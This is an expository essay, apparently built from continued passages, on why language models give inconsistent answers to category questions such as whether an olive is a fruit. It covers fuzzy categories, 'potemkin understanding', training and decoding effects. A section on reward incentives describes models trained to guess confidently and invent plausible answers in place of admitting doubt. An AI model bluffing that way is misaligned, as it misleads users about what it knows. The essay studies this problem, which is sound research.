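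These numbers look like probabilities, but they break a basic rule of probability. Suppose each student has a fixed opinion on whether an olive is a fruit and on whether it is a vegetable, and accepts "fruit or vegetable" whenever at least one of the two applies. Out of ten students, five would say "fruit" and one would say "vegetable", so at most six could accept "fruit or vegetable". In the experiment, eight did. In general, fixed opinions require

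max(P(F), P(V)) ≤ P(F or V) ≤ min(1, P(F) + P(V))

where F stands for "fruit" and V for "vegetable". Several other items break the rule too:

| Item | Fruit | Vegetable | Fruit or vegetable | What fixed opinions would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olive | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Coconut | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Elderberry | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Tomato | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

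Only the tomato fits this view. The weights leave out undecided students, so part of the olive's excess could come from students who were unsure whether it was a fruit and unsure whether it was a vegetable, but sure that it was one or the other. That would not explain the elderberry, which every student with an opinion called a fruit, though only 80 per cent accepted it as "a fruit or a vegetable".

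Fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of membership, doesn't solve the problem. Its standard rule gives "A or B" the larger of the two weights, which would be 0.5 for the olive. Aerts instead uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics, where two possibilities can interfere with each other, and shows that it can fit the data closely. A simpler explanation is that people treat "fruits or vegetables" as a single category, roughly what a greengrocer sells. Someone who hesitates to call mushrooms vegetables would still put them in that category. Under either explanation, people do not answer by combining a stored list of fruits with a stored list of vegetables.

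This matters for consistency tests that link several questions. A model might answer that an olive is not a fruit and not a vegetable, but that it is one or the other. These answers are logically contradictory, but some people give them too. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, found something similar for hierarchies. His subjects accepted general statements about categories although they were aware of counterexamples. For example, someone might agree that a car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture. A test that treats everyday categories as strictly nested will mark such answers as errors. Olives, drupes and fruits in the botanical sense are strictly nested, so inconsistent answers about them are still errors.

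### Degrees of membership in language models

Researchers in language technology were slow to stop treating category membership as a yes/no matter. In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked English speakers "To what degree is X a type of Y?" for 2,616 pairs of concepts, with at least ten people rating each pair. Different people's ratings correlated at about 0.85. People who would disagree over a yes or no may therefore still agree that an item is an in-between case, although the easy pairs in the set partly explain the correlation. The question deliberately mixes typicality with membership, so an intermediate score can also mean that an item is a clear but unusual member. The language software of the time fell far short of matching the ratings.

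Misra and Rayz later looked for gradual boundaries in RoBERTa, an early language model, using words for temperature. They gave it 13,410 pairs of sentences and recorded the probability it assigned to the second following from the first. Given "It is 70 degrees in the living room", the model assigned a probability of 0.93 to the room being cool, 0.90 to warm and 0.71 to hot, but only 0.002 to cold. Its scores generally changed gradually with the temperature, as they should for vague words, but they were noisy, and at 50°C "cold" scored higher than "hot".

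Current models are far better at this kind of judgement, and researchers can now compare them with experts. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had models and three professional lexicographers choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. On 307 hard items, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha:

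| | Fine senses | Coarse senses |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| Models with experts | 0.551 | 0.812 |

The fine senses come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that draws very narrow distinctions. In a sentence saying there was "no evidence" that a jury had acted out of passion, two experts chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and one chose the legal sense. The coarse version merges these two senses. All three experts chose the same fine sense for 35.5 per cent of the items they reviewed, and the same coarse sense for 63.1 per cent. Merging senses at random would also have raised agreement, but only by about half as much.

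With coarse senses, the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This supports the idea that many of the models' apparent errors involve distinctions that people cannot draw reliably either. With fine senses, the models did significantly worse than the experts, so unclear distinctions do not explain all of the errors. The models also agreed with each other much more than the experts did, with a coarse kappa of 0.93, which Philippov and colleagues attribute to shared biases.

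Choosing a word's sense in a sentence is a different task from answering a category question, and the researchers had used models to pick out the hard items. Still, the study suggests that context helps. When the researchers shuffled the order of the possible senses in the full benchmark of 4,861 items, five recent models chose the same sense about 96 per cent of the time. Those items came with several sentences of surrounding text, which "Is an olive a fruit?" lacks.

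### What a single confident answer leaves out

Unclear categories may excuse a model for changing its answer about the olive, but its confidence is harder to defend. Verheyen and colleagues note that people tend to be slower and less sure when they classify borderline cases. A model's "yes", however, can sound as certain for an olive as for an apple.

In their paper on ambiguity collapse, Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a user who gets a plain yes or no misses the other reasonable readings, and may not even learn that the case was borderline. They cite an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to look for library books depicting "sex acts", which a law had prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, and a plain yes or no leaves out the reasons on each side. A short explanation of why the case is hard might serve the user better.

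An answer can also leave its standard unstated. An employer who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant may get a name without learning whether the model gave more weight to productivity or leadership. In a lower-stakes case, the answer "An olive has a seed inside, which makes it a fruit" implies that the botanical standard is the only one.

Making the model say "yes" every time would raise its consistency score without solving this problem. A model that named both senses every time would be just as consistent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement between models could even make matters worse by creating the impression that only one reading is correct. They accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful, and they set aside questions where the context makes one reading clearly right. For example, a student revising for a botany exam needs only the "yes".

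### Errors on clear cases

Unclear categories cannot explain why a model would call an olive a vehicle. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students had no trouble judging that a cucumber is not furniture.

A defender of the view could reply that people make careless mistakes too. In the experiment by Verheyen and colleagues, only 8 of the 132 items, including goldfish and hammer, got the same answer in both sessions from every student. But a single slip by one of the 60 students was enough to exclude an item from those 8. If a model repeatedly classified olives as vehicles, carelessness of this kind would be a poor explanation. It would not help to suppose that the model had an unusual standard for vehicles, because the same could be said of any wrong answer, and then no evidence could count against the view.

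Some failures in the consistency tests, such as ChatGPT's rejection of its own sum and the errors with negation, do not involve borderline cases. Similar errors about categories, especially about implausible members, raise the question of whether models have stable concepts at all.

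## The view that the model has no stable concept

Someone who knows what a fruit is can define the word, name some fruits, and say that a peach is one and a bicycle isn't. In people these abilities usually go together, because they draw on the same knowledge. A language model could acquire them separately, learning the definition from botany textbooks and the examples from shopping lists, and still have no single concept of fruit that all its answers draw on.

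If the model has no stable concept of a category, its answer about an olive depends on what its training text associates with the words of the question. Those associations are mixed, so the answer is unstable. The same process could also produce mistakes about clear cases.

### Asking about implausible members

A model may only need to recall patterns in its training text to answer "Is a car a vehicle?", so the question is a poor test of whether it has a concept of vehicles. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) therefore also asked AI systems questions such as "Is an olive a vehicle?". Hardly anyone writes that an olive is not a vehicle, so a model probably has to work this out from what it knows about olives and vehicles, as people do without effort.

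The items came from Rosch and Mervis's study of typicality, which listed 20 members for each of six superordinate categories: fruit, vegetables, vehicles, furniture, clothing and weapons. The researchers asked whether objects belonged to their own category and whether they belonged to mismatched ones. Pairing all 120 items with all six categories would give 720 questions, 600 of them mismatched. Human participants also answered both kinds of question, so the researchers had a direct human baseline.

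Unlike people, the models put "words" in categories such as vehicles and clothing, classed several vegetables as fruit, and counted members of other categories as weapons.

The errors with vegetables are the weakest evidence for a missing concept. Rosch and Mervis's vegetables include peas, tomatoes and pumpkins, which are all botanically fruits. A model that used the botanical sense would disagree with most people but still be applying a good concept. Some of the answers about weapons may also be defensible, since the list of vehicles includes a tank and almost any heavy object can serve as a weapon. A model that accepts more objects as weapons than people do has a broader concept of weapons, but that concept can still be stable.

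The models' answers about "words" are harder to excuse. Rosch and Mervis put "words" near the bottom of their list of weapons, presumably because words can hurt. People also call words a vehicle for ideas, and writers speak of clothing a thought in words. Such phrases might explain the answers, but a person who knows them would still not say that words are vehicles. A model that said so because of a figure of speech would be answering from associations between words, as this view describes.

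Rane and her colleagues also show that these mismatches lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks, which matters for AI safety. Rane, Ho and colleagues raised this concern earlier in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, arguing that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand the world. For example, a model told to keep weapons off an online marketplace would remove the wrong things if it counted kitchen tools as weapons, however well it understood the purpose of the rule.

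Testing whether a concept is stable requires comparing different uses of it. A wrong answer about an implausible member doesn't show that the concept is unstable, because the model might give the same wrong answer every time.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compares how models define concepts with how they use them. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

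The argument for this view starts from how exams work. A teacher can't ask a student about every possible haiku, so they ask for a definition or a few examples and infer from the answers whether the student understands the concept. This is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, and a short test will reveal it.

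To state this precisely, let an interpretation f of a concept assign 1 to every valid example or definition x and 0 to every invalid one, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for any interpretation f that a person might have,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it answers every exam question about the concept correctly but misinterprets the concept in other cases. Exams designed for people are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. Otherwise, a model can pass an exam and still fail on questions that any person with the same result would find easy.

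The researchers treated a correct definition as the initial sign that a model understood a concept. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. These were 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they fitted the concept or no longer did.

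The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly. In classification, a model that guesses will be right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1:

potemkin rate for classification = 2 × share of wrong answers

Suppose a model correctly defines slant rhyme, in which two words nearly rhyme, and then judges ten pairs of words, five of which are slant rhymes. If it misjudges three pairs, its potemkin rate is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it also gets three out of ten edits wrong, its rate for editing is 0.3, because that score is not doubled. If its definition had been wrong, none of these answers would count.

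Overall, the rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The first figure means that models misclassified about 27.5 per cent of examples, not 55 per cent. Without the doubling, the average shares of wrong answers for the seven models were:

| Concepts | Classifying (%) | Generating (%) | Editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
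| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

Models were worst at classifying psychological biases but best at generating examples of them, and the reverse was true for game theory. This suggests that missing concepts did not cause most of the errors, because a model that lacks a concept should do badly on it in every task.

Differences between the tasks may explain this. To test how well models classified biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and treated the majority verdict of three psychologists as correct. Competent people could disagree about whether an anxious post about a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism". In game theory, the models had to build tables of payoffs under conditions such as never repeating a number, so a model that understood zero-sum games could still fail by repeating one. The generation scores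 are also based on only one response per model and concept.

### Older studies of everyday things

None of the 32 concepts is a superordinate category like fruit or furniture. Three older studies used questions closer to categorisation, but their models are long out of date.

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) studied how people and models organise two groups of things, one of tools and one of reptiles and amphibians. Their three methods were listing the features of each item, rating the similarity of pairs, and judging similarity within sets of three. Someone who thinks alligators and crocodiles are much alike should show this in all three tasks.

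People's results agreed across the methods and between Dutch and North American participants. Each model's results from a single method were fairly close to the human ones, but its results from different methods agreed less than people's did. A study that used only one method would have made the models look much more like people.

Low agreement between methods fits the view that models lack a stable concept better than any single wrong answer does, and the human baseline comes from the same tasks. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people rely on a common core of meaning that changes little between tasks, while a model such as GPT-3 computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs*, a commentary on the study, attributes the human core to seeing and handling objects. But a model confused by one of the tasks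 would give noisy answers to it, which would reduce the agreement between methods even if the model had a stable concept.

In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) gave early models such as BERT and GPT-2 sentences like "A robin is a bird" and measured the probability of the category word given the rest of the sentence. They tested 565 items in ten categories, including fruit, vehicles and furniture. The probabilities correlated modestly, between 0.24 and 0.41, with typicality ratings that Rosch had collected from 209 people.

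They also tested how models extend new information from an item to its category. People who learn something new about robins are more likely to believe it of all birds than people who learn the same thing about penguins. The models read sentences with invented words, such as "Robins can dax", and then assigned a probability to "All birds can dax". After adjusting for the models' tendency to repeat phrases, the researchers found correlations of 0.27 to 0.45 with typicality.

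The robin test used a much simpler program as its baseline. This program predicts each word from at most the four words before it, using sequences found in Wikipedia. Its results had the weakest correlation with human ratings, but several of the smaller language models were barely better. A program can therefore show some apparent knowledge of typicality without having anything that deserves to be called a concept. But larger models generally did better, and a low probability for "fruit" after "An olive is a" need not indicate doubt, because many other words could come next.

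*Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* (Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) tested language models on the parts of 100 familiar things, such as eggs, trees and flashlights. For each one, three people drew diagrams of how the parts fit together. The diagrams yielded 11,720 true or false statements, such as that a tree's trunk is above its roots. GPT-3 judged 54 per cent of them correctly, and Macaw, a smaller question-answering model, 59 per cent. Answering "true" every time would also have scored 59 per cent.

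Each model also gave answers that contradicted one another. One model accepted both that an egg's yolk surrounds the shell and that the shell surrounds the yolk. The researchers checked the answers against four kinds of rule, including that "above" and "below" are opposites and that if A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. Where a rule applied, GPT-3's answers broke it 43 per cent of the time and Macaw's 19 per cent.

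By comparison, the people who drew the diagrams contradicted each other on only 80 of the 11,720 statements, or 0.68 per cent. The comparison favours people, because they chose which relations to draw and could leave out any they were unsure of, while the models had to answer about every pair of parts. Statements about parts also differ from category questions, since writers seldom mention that a yolk is inside a shell but often mention that an apple is a fruit.

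### A missing concept or an unused one

A model that fails to apply a definition may lack the concept, or may have it and fail to use it. The leading example in the potemkin paper points to a failure of use. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when it had to complete a poem with a word that rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it apparently answered that they do not. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. But the model could evidently apply the concept of rhyme when checking the word, even though it failed to do so when choosing it.

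Gu and her colleagues found something similar in the answers about parts. They used a separate program to find the set of answers that kept as much of each model's confidence in the statements as possible without breaking any of the rules. The program had no information of its own about eggs or trees, yet accuracy rose from 54 to 70 per cent for GPT-3 and from 59 to 79 per cent for Macaw. The models must have held a good deal of correct information about how things fit together, although their separate answers did not reflect it coherently.

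Mancoridis and colleagues designed a test to detect whether a model had a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept. They asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether its own texts were examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out a chain of thought before answering, contradicted themselves no more than about 2 per cent of the time.

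DeepSeek-R1's results for psychological biases are particularly hard to explain by the lack of a stable concept. The model never contradicted itself about the 110 texts it had written, but it disagreed with the psychologists on roughly 41 per cent of the judgements about Reddit posts. It may have had a stable concept of each bias that differed from theirs, or the posts may have been harder to classify than its own examples.

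Two reasoning models did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on another test. Each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, deliberately added a subtle error to some of the answers, and then graded them. The grade differed from the expected one about 33 per cent of the time for o3-mini and 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 18 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. But some mismatches may have occurred because a model failed to insert a real error or graded too strictly, and these would be weak evidence about its grasp of the concept.

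Other researchers have looked for concepts inside the network. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes signs that several models internally distinguish commonplace, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events, in a way that predicts human judgements. That would be surprising if models had only a loose collection of phrases, but distinguishing kinds of event is a different task from classifying an olive.

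Those who hold that models lack concepts could reply that a concept the model doesn't use is no help to a user. If "concept" means an ability to sort things correctly, then a model that sorts badly lacks the concept to that extent, whatever its network contains. The dispute is partly about the meaning of a word, but it affects what a developer should do. A model that lacks a concept needs further training, while one that fails to use a concept may need only a different prompt or a check on its answers.

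### How well people and newer models do

People also recite definitions that they can't apply. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply to the potemkin study on the forum LessWrong, points out that students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams. If so, a correct definition doesn't reliably show understanding even in people, and people and models differ less than the theory requires.

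Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They also tested models that had classified several examples correctly as well as giving the definition, and found that these were only modestly more likely to succeed later. However, success was a demanding standard, because it meant getting ten further questions right. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

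The researchers collected examples of errors that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. They did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people, so the examples show that some errors are strange, but not how the overall error rate compares with a person's. For the Reddit posts, a natural baseline would be how often one psychologist disagrees with the majority.

The LessWrong reply guesses that people would make fewer errors than the 20 to 30 per cent it calculates for models, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly. It also objects that doubling the scores inflates them. Doubling is a legitimate correction for guessing in the classification task, but the reply mistakenly halves the generation and editing rates as well, which understates the models' errors.

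Mancoridis and Hitzig's consistency tests partly repeat the older test on newer models. The newer models scored 0.89 on single valid examples, compared with an equivalent figure of 0.78 for the nine older models, although the older test also included non-examples and used different concepts. The newer models did much worse on lists of examples, so the problem persisted.

Recent models can also be unreliable about definitions themselves. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, a 2026 study of technical terms, asked models to spot definitions that the researchers had falsified. All the models missed the same 69, of which 62 had structural changes, such as leaving out a necessary part. For example, one definition of a "conversational" system omitted that the interaction was between the system and its user. The researchers acknowledge that people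 would also find such omissions hard to notice. A reader who knows what the word means may supply the missing part without realising it, so this error could come from having a concept rather than lacking one.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found a gap between describing and doing in a task where competing sellers choose positions in a market. The study compares this gap to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 19 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the experimental condition, but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it described and carried out correct strategies at the same rate, 25.9 per cent. Both models usually failed even to describe a good strategy, so fluent definitions were not hiding a lack of skill. In another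 condition, GPT-5-mini carried out correct strategies in only 7.4 per cent of cases, so its apparent know-how depended heavily on how the researchers set up the task.

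## The view that training and decoding distort what the model knows

A third view holds that a model learns enough from its training text to classify an olive sensibly, but that much inconsistency about categories arises because some of this knowledge doesn't affect its answers. Similarly, GPT-4o had information it did not use when it chose "soft" to rhyme with "out" and then apparently denied that the words rhyme.

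Post-training may change the probabilities that the model learned from text, and decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into words, may produce an answer that represents them poorly. Neither could distort knowledge that the model never had, so the view depends on evidence that text alone can teach a model which things belong to which categories.

### Learning membership from text

Writers often reveal in passing which category something belongs to. "Fruits such as olives" implies that an olive is a fruit, and in 1992 the computer scientist Marti Hearst proposed a set of such patterns as signs that one thing is a kind of another. The contexts in which words appear also give clues. "Animal" fits almost any sentence that "dog" fits, such as one about feeding or a visit to the vet, but "dog" does not fit a sentence about an animal with feathers. A model that learns which words fit where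 could infer that dogs are animals even if no sentence stated it.

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, tested two small Qwen3 models on 16,903 questions of the form "Is it true that a koala is a type of animal?" They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so random word choice could not affect the result. On a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to the two answers, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 78.5 and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 88.5. Always answering "no" would have scored about 47.

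The researchers made the false pairings at random, so many must have been as implausible as an olive and a vehicle. The larger model could not have scored 88.5 without rejecting the great majority of them. This is evidence that models know something about combinations nobody writes about, although random pairings include few borderline cases.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues connected each language model to a network that had learned from images without any text. They trained only the connection between the two, using narrow labels such as "sparrow" and "koala". The combined system identified pictures of sparrows as birds more often than chance, although this training had included no questions about birds. The link between sparrows and birds must have come from the language model. But when the researchers scrambled the labels, so that "cardinal" might go with pictures of hummus,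 the system did no better than chance on broader categories. The language model had not changed, so it still had the knowledge, but the system could no longer apply it.

The same training text teaches conflicting standards. Suppose a model treats the botanical and culinary senses as equally likely readings of "Is an olive a fruit?". In the botanical sense it would always say yes, and in the culinary sense it would say yes with a probability of 0.4. Then

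P(yes) = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7

The model has definite information about one sense and reasonable doubt about the other, but a plain "yes" or "no" conveys neither. The question is ambiguous both on this view and on the one that blames unclear categories, but on this view the fault is that the model knows about the ambiguity and doesn't mention it.

Ignorance is a more likely cause of error when a fact is rare. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot work out from a pattern. They prove that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model without post-training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get facts wrong that many texts repeat, such as the capitals of countries. The fact that an olive is a fruit is presumably also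 repeated often, but an obscure plant might be mentioned only once.

Their more general theorem is about the gap between producing a valid reply and recognising one. Suppose a model has to judge a set of replies, half of them valid and half of them errors. Roughly,

rate of errors in its own replies ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged replies

The factor of two disappears when only two replies are possible, because choosing the right reply is then the same task as recognising it. The theorem is therefore more relevant to the reasons a model gives than to its "yes" or "no". A model giving reasons for an answer about olives could write a great many false things, and it has to avoid all of them.

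### Rewards for a definite answer

A model that knows both senses of "fruit" could mention both. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages replies that express doubt. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Any guess with some chance of being right earns more on average than a blank, so the student should always guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

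*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and data, so the scores can influence a model even if nobody trains it on the benchmark.

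The argument needs some adjustment for category questions. Unlike a question about someone's birthday, which has one right answer that the model may not have learned, "Is an olive a fruit?" has two defensible answers, and the model may have learned both. "I don't know" would therefore be a poor reply. But right-or-wrong scoring also gives no credit for asking what the user means, and it may give none for explaining both senses if the accepted answer is "yes".

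Human judges may also push the assistant towards inventing answers. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer, then train the assistant to score highly on it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference. The assistant then scores higher for a plausible invention than for admitting that it is unsure.

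There is some direct evidence that post-training distorts a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right about 70 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good replies, and less so afterwards. The result covers one old model and doesn't show whether scoring, human preferences or something else caused the change. Kalai and colleagues also note that post-training reduces common misconceptions that models pick up from their training text.

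As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above t. With t set at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.7 − (0.3 × 3) = −0.2, so the model should decline. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the model should answer. For the olive, a scorer would also have to give credit for a reply that names both senses.

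### The One-Word Census

Post-training may also narrow the range of answers a model gives. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Nearly every model answered each prompt eight times, in separate conversations. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95 per cent for tools, and "carrot" 92 per cent for vegetables.

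People's answers vary much more than the models' do. In a survey of American students from around 2004, only 31 per cent named oak first when listing trees. For fruit, 14 per cent named orange first, while the models gave it in 3 of 828 answers. The comparison is imperfect, because the students were writing long lists and the models had to choose one word, but the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh compared.

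The models' favourite answers are usually not the most common words. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 answers about vegetables. In just 14 of the 96 categories, the favourite was also the most frequent in English of the words the models gave. If the models had chosen among those words in proportion to their frequency in English, the favourite would have received an average of 12 per cent of answers, rather than the 63 per cent it did receive.

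To find when in training the favourites become dominant, Parikh tested open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The stages were, in order, text prediction, supervised fine-tuning on sample replies, preference training on pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of each copy's answers that matched the favourite of the 105 models.

| After this stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
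|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 23 | 25 | 5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54 | 37 | 22 |
| Preference training | 58 | 43 | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57 | 42 | 18 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest change in all three. But part of that change comes from learning to answer at all, since a model trained only to predict text may continue a prompt without answering it. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities that each copy gave to about six popular answers per category. Before any post-training, the largest model already ranked the overall favourite first in 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the favourite's average share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58, strengthening a preference the model had already learned from text.

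In the census, models name examples of a category but do not judge whether a given item belongs to it. A model that never names an orange when asked for a fruit would presumably still answer yes if asked whether an orange is one. This fits the view that a model can have knowledge that does not appear in its answers, but it does not explain well why a model answers yes about the olive one day and no the next. Models that give "oak" eight times out of eight are extremely consistent. If fine-tuning concentrates the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the same way, it should make repeated answers agree more often, including wrong ones.

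Narrowing could still cause answers to change when a question is reworded. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, "diamond" made up 30 per cent of the answers. When he asked a smaller group of 44 models for a precious stone, "diamond" made up 88 per cent. Likewise, a model might lean strongly towards "yes" for one phrasing of the olive question and towards "no" for another.

### What temperature does to a doubtful answer

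Suppose that a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3. The temperature setting, T, changes these figures before the software draws a word. With only two possible answers, the new probability of the first is

P_T(yes) = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

where p is the original probability. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. At a temperature of 2, the formula takes square roots instead and gives 0.604. As before, two independent runs disagree with probability 2 × P_T(yes) × P_T(no). For comparison, the table includes a clear case, with a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01 when asked whether an olive is a vehicle.

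| Temperature | "Yes" to fruit | Two runs disagree | "Yes" to vehicle | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 26% | 0.0001 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.700 | 42% | 0.010 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.604 | 48% | 0.091 | 17% |

Answers to the doubtful question vary a good deal even at a low temperature. At a high temperature, a model that assigns the right answer to the clear question a probability of 99 per cent before temperature scaling still produces an absurd answer about one time in eleven. Random sampling can therefore account for occasional mistakes about clear cases.

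Sampling temperature cannot account for a mistake that a model makes most of the time, because raising the temperature does not change which answer is more probable. If a model answers that words are vehicles in nine runs out of ten, the cause is in the probabilities it assigns to the answers.

The right temperature can also correct raw probabilities that understate a model's doubt. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model's confidence best matched its accuracy at a temperature of 3.3, which turns a raw probability of 0.99 into about 0.80. At that temperature, confidence and accuracy differed by about 9 percentage points on average. The raw probabilities were too extreme but still contained information about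 which answers were doubtful.

### Greedy decoding

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, but a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 will then answer "Yes" every time, and readers can't tell from its answers that the alternatives had a combined probability of 0.3.

The most probable first word can also lead to an answer that is less probable overall. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.40, "Yes" 0.35 and "Botanically" 0.25, and that "Botanically" always leads to "yes". The total probability of a "yes" answer is then 60 per cent. Greedy decoding considers only the next token, so it picks "No" in every run. The answers are consistent, but they are the opposite of the most common answer if the software drew words at random according to their probabilities. Beam search reduces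 this problem by keeping several partial replies and comparing their total probabilities, but it takes more computation.

Even requesting greedy decoding may not produce identical replies. Some services ignore the setting. When Parikh repeated the census at a temperature of zero, 47 of the 105 models showed as much variety as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

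Rounding can cause differences too. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the last digits. In a common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A server may group its calculations differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are too small to turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. But when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one comes first, and every later token then depends on that choice. Near ties are more likely to occur somewhere in a long chain of thought, so two greedy runs may start identically and reach different answers.

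### When the answer comes first

Many replies to yes/no questions open with the answer, and in written text "Yes" is rarely followed immediately by an argument for "no". If a model samples the wrong opening word by chance, it will usually go on to give reasons for that answer anyway.

In an informal test in 2025, a user asked ChatGPT whether two statements were both false: that the earth revolves around the sun, and that chameleons are mammals. It replied that both were false, and explained that the first was false because the earth orbits the sun. In another case, it correctly factored 143 into 11 × 13 but still called it false that 143 is composite, meaning that it has such factors. The tester suggested that ChatGPT had echoed the question by opening with "Both statements are", which left few natural ways to continue. These are selected failures, mostly from GPT-4, and GPT-5 got almost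 all of the tester's questions right.

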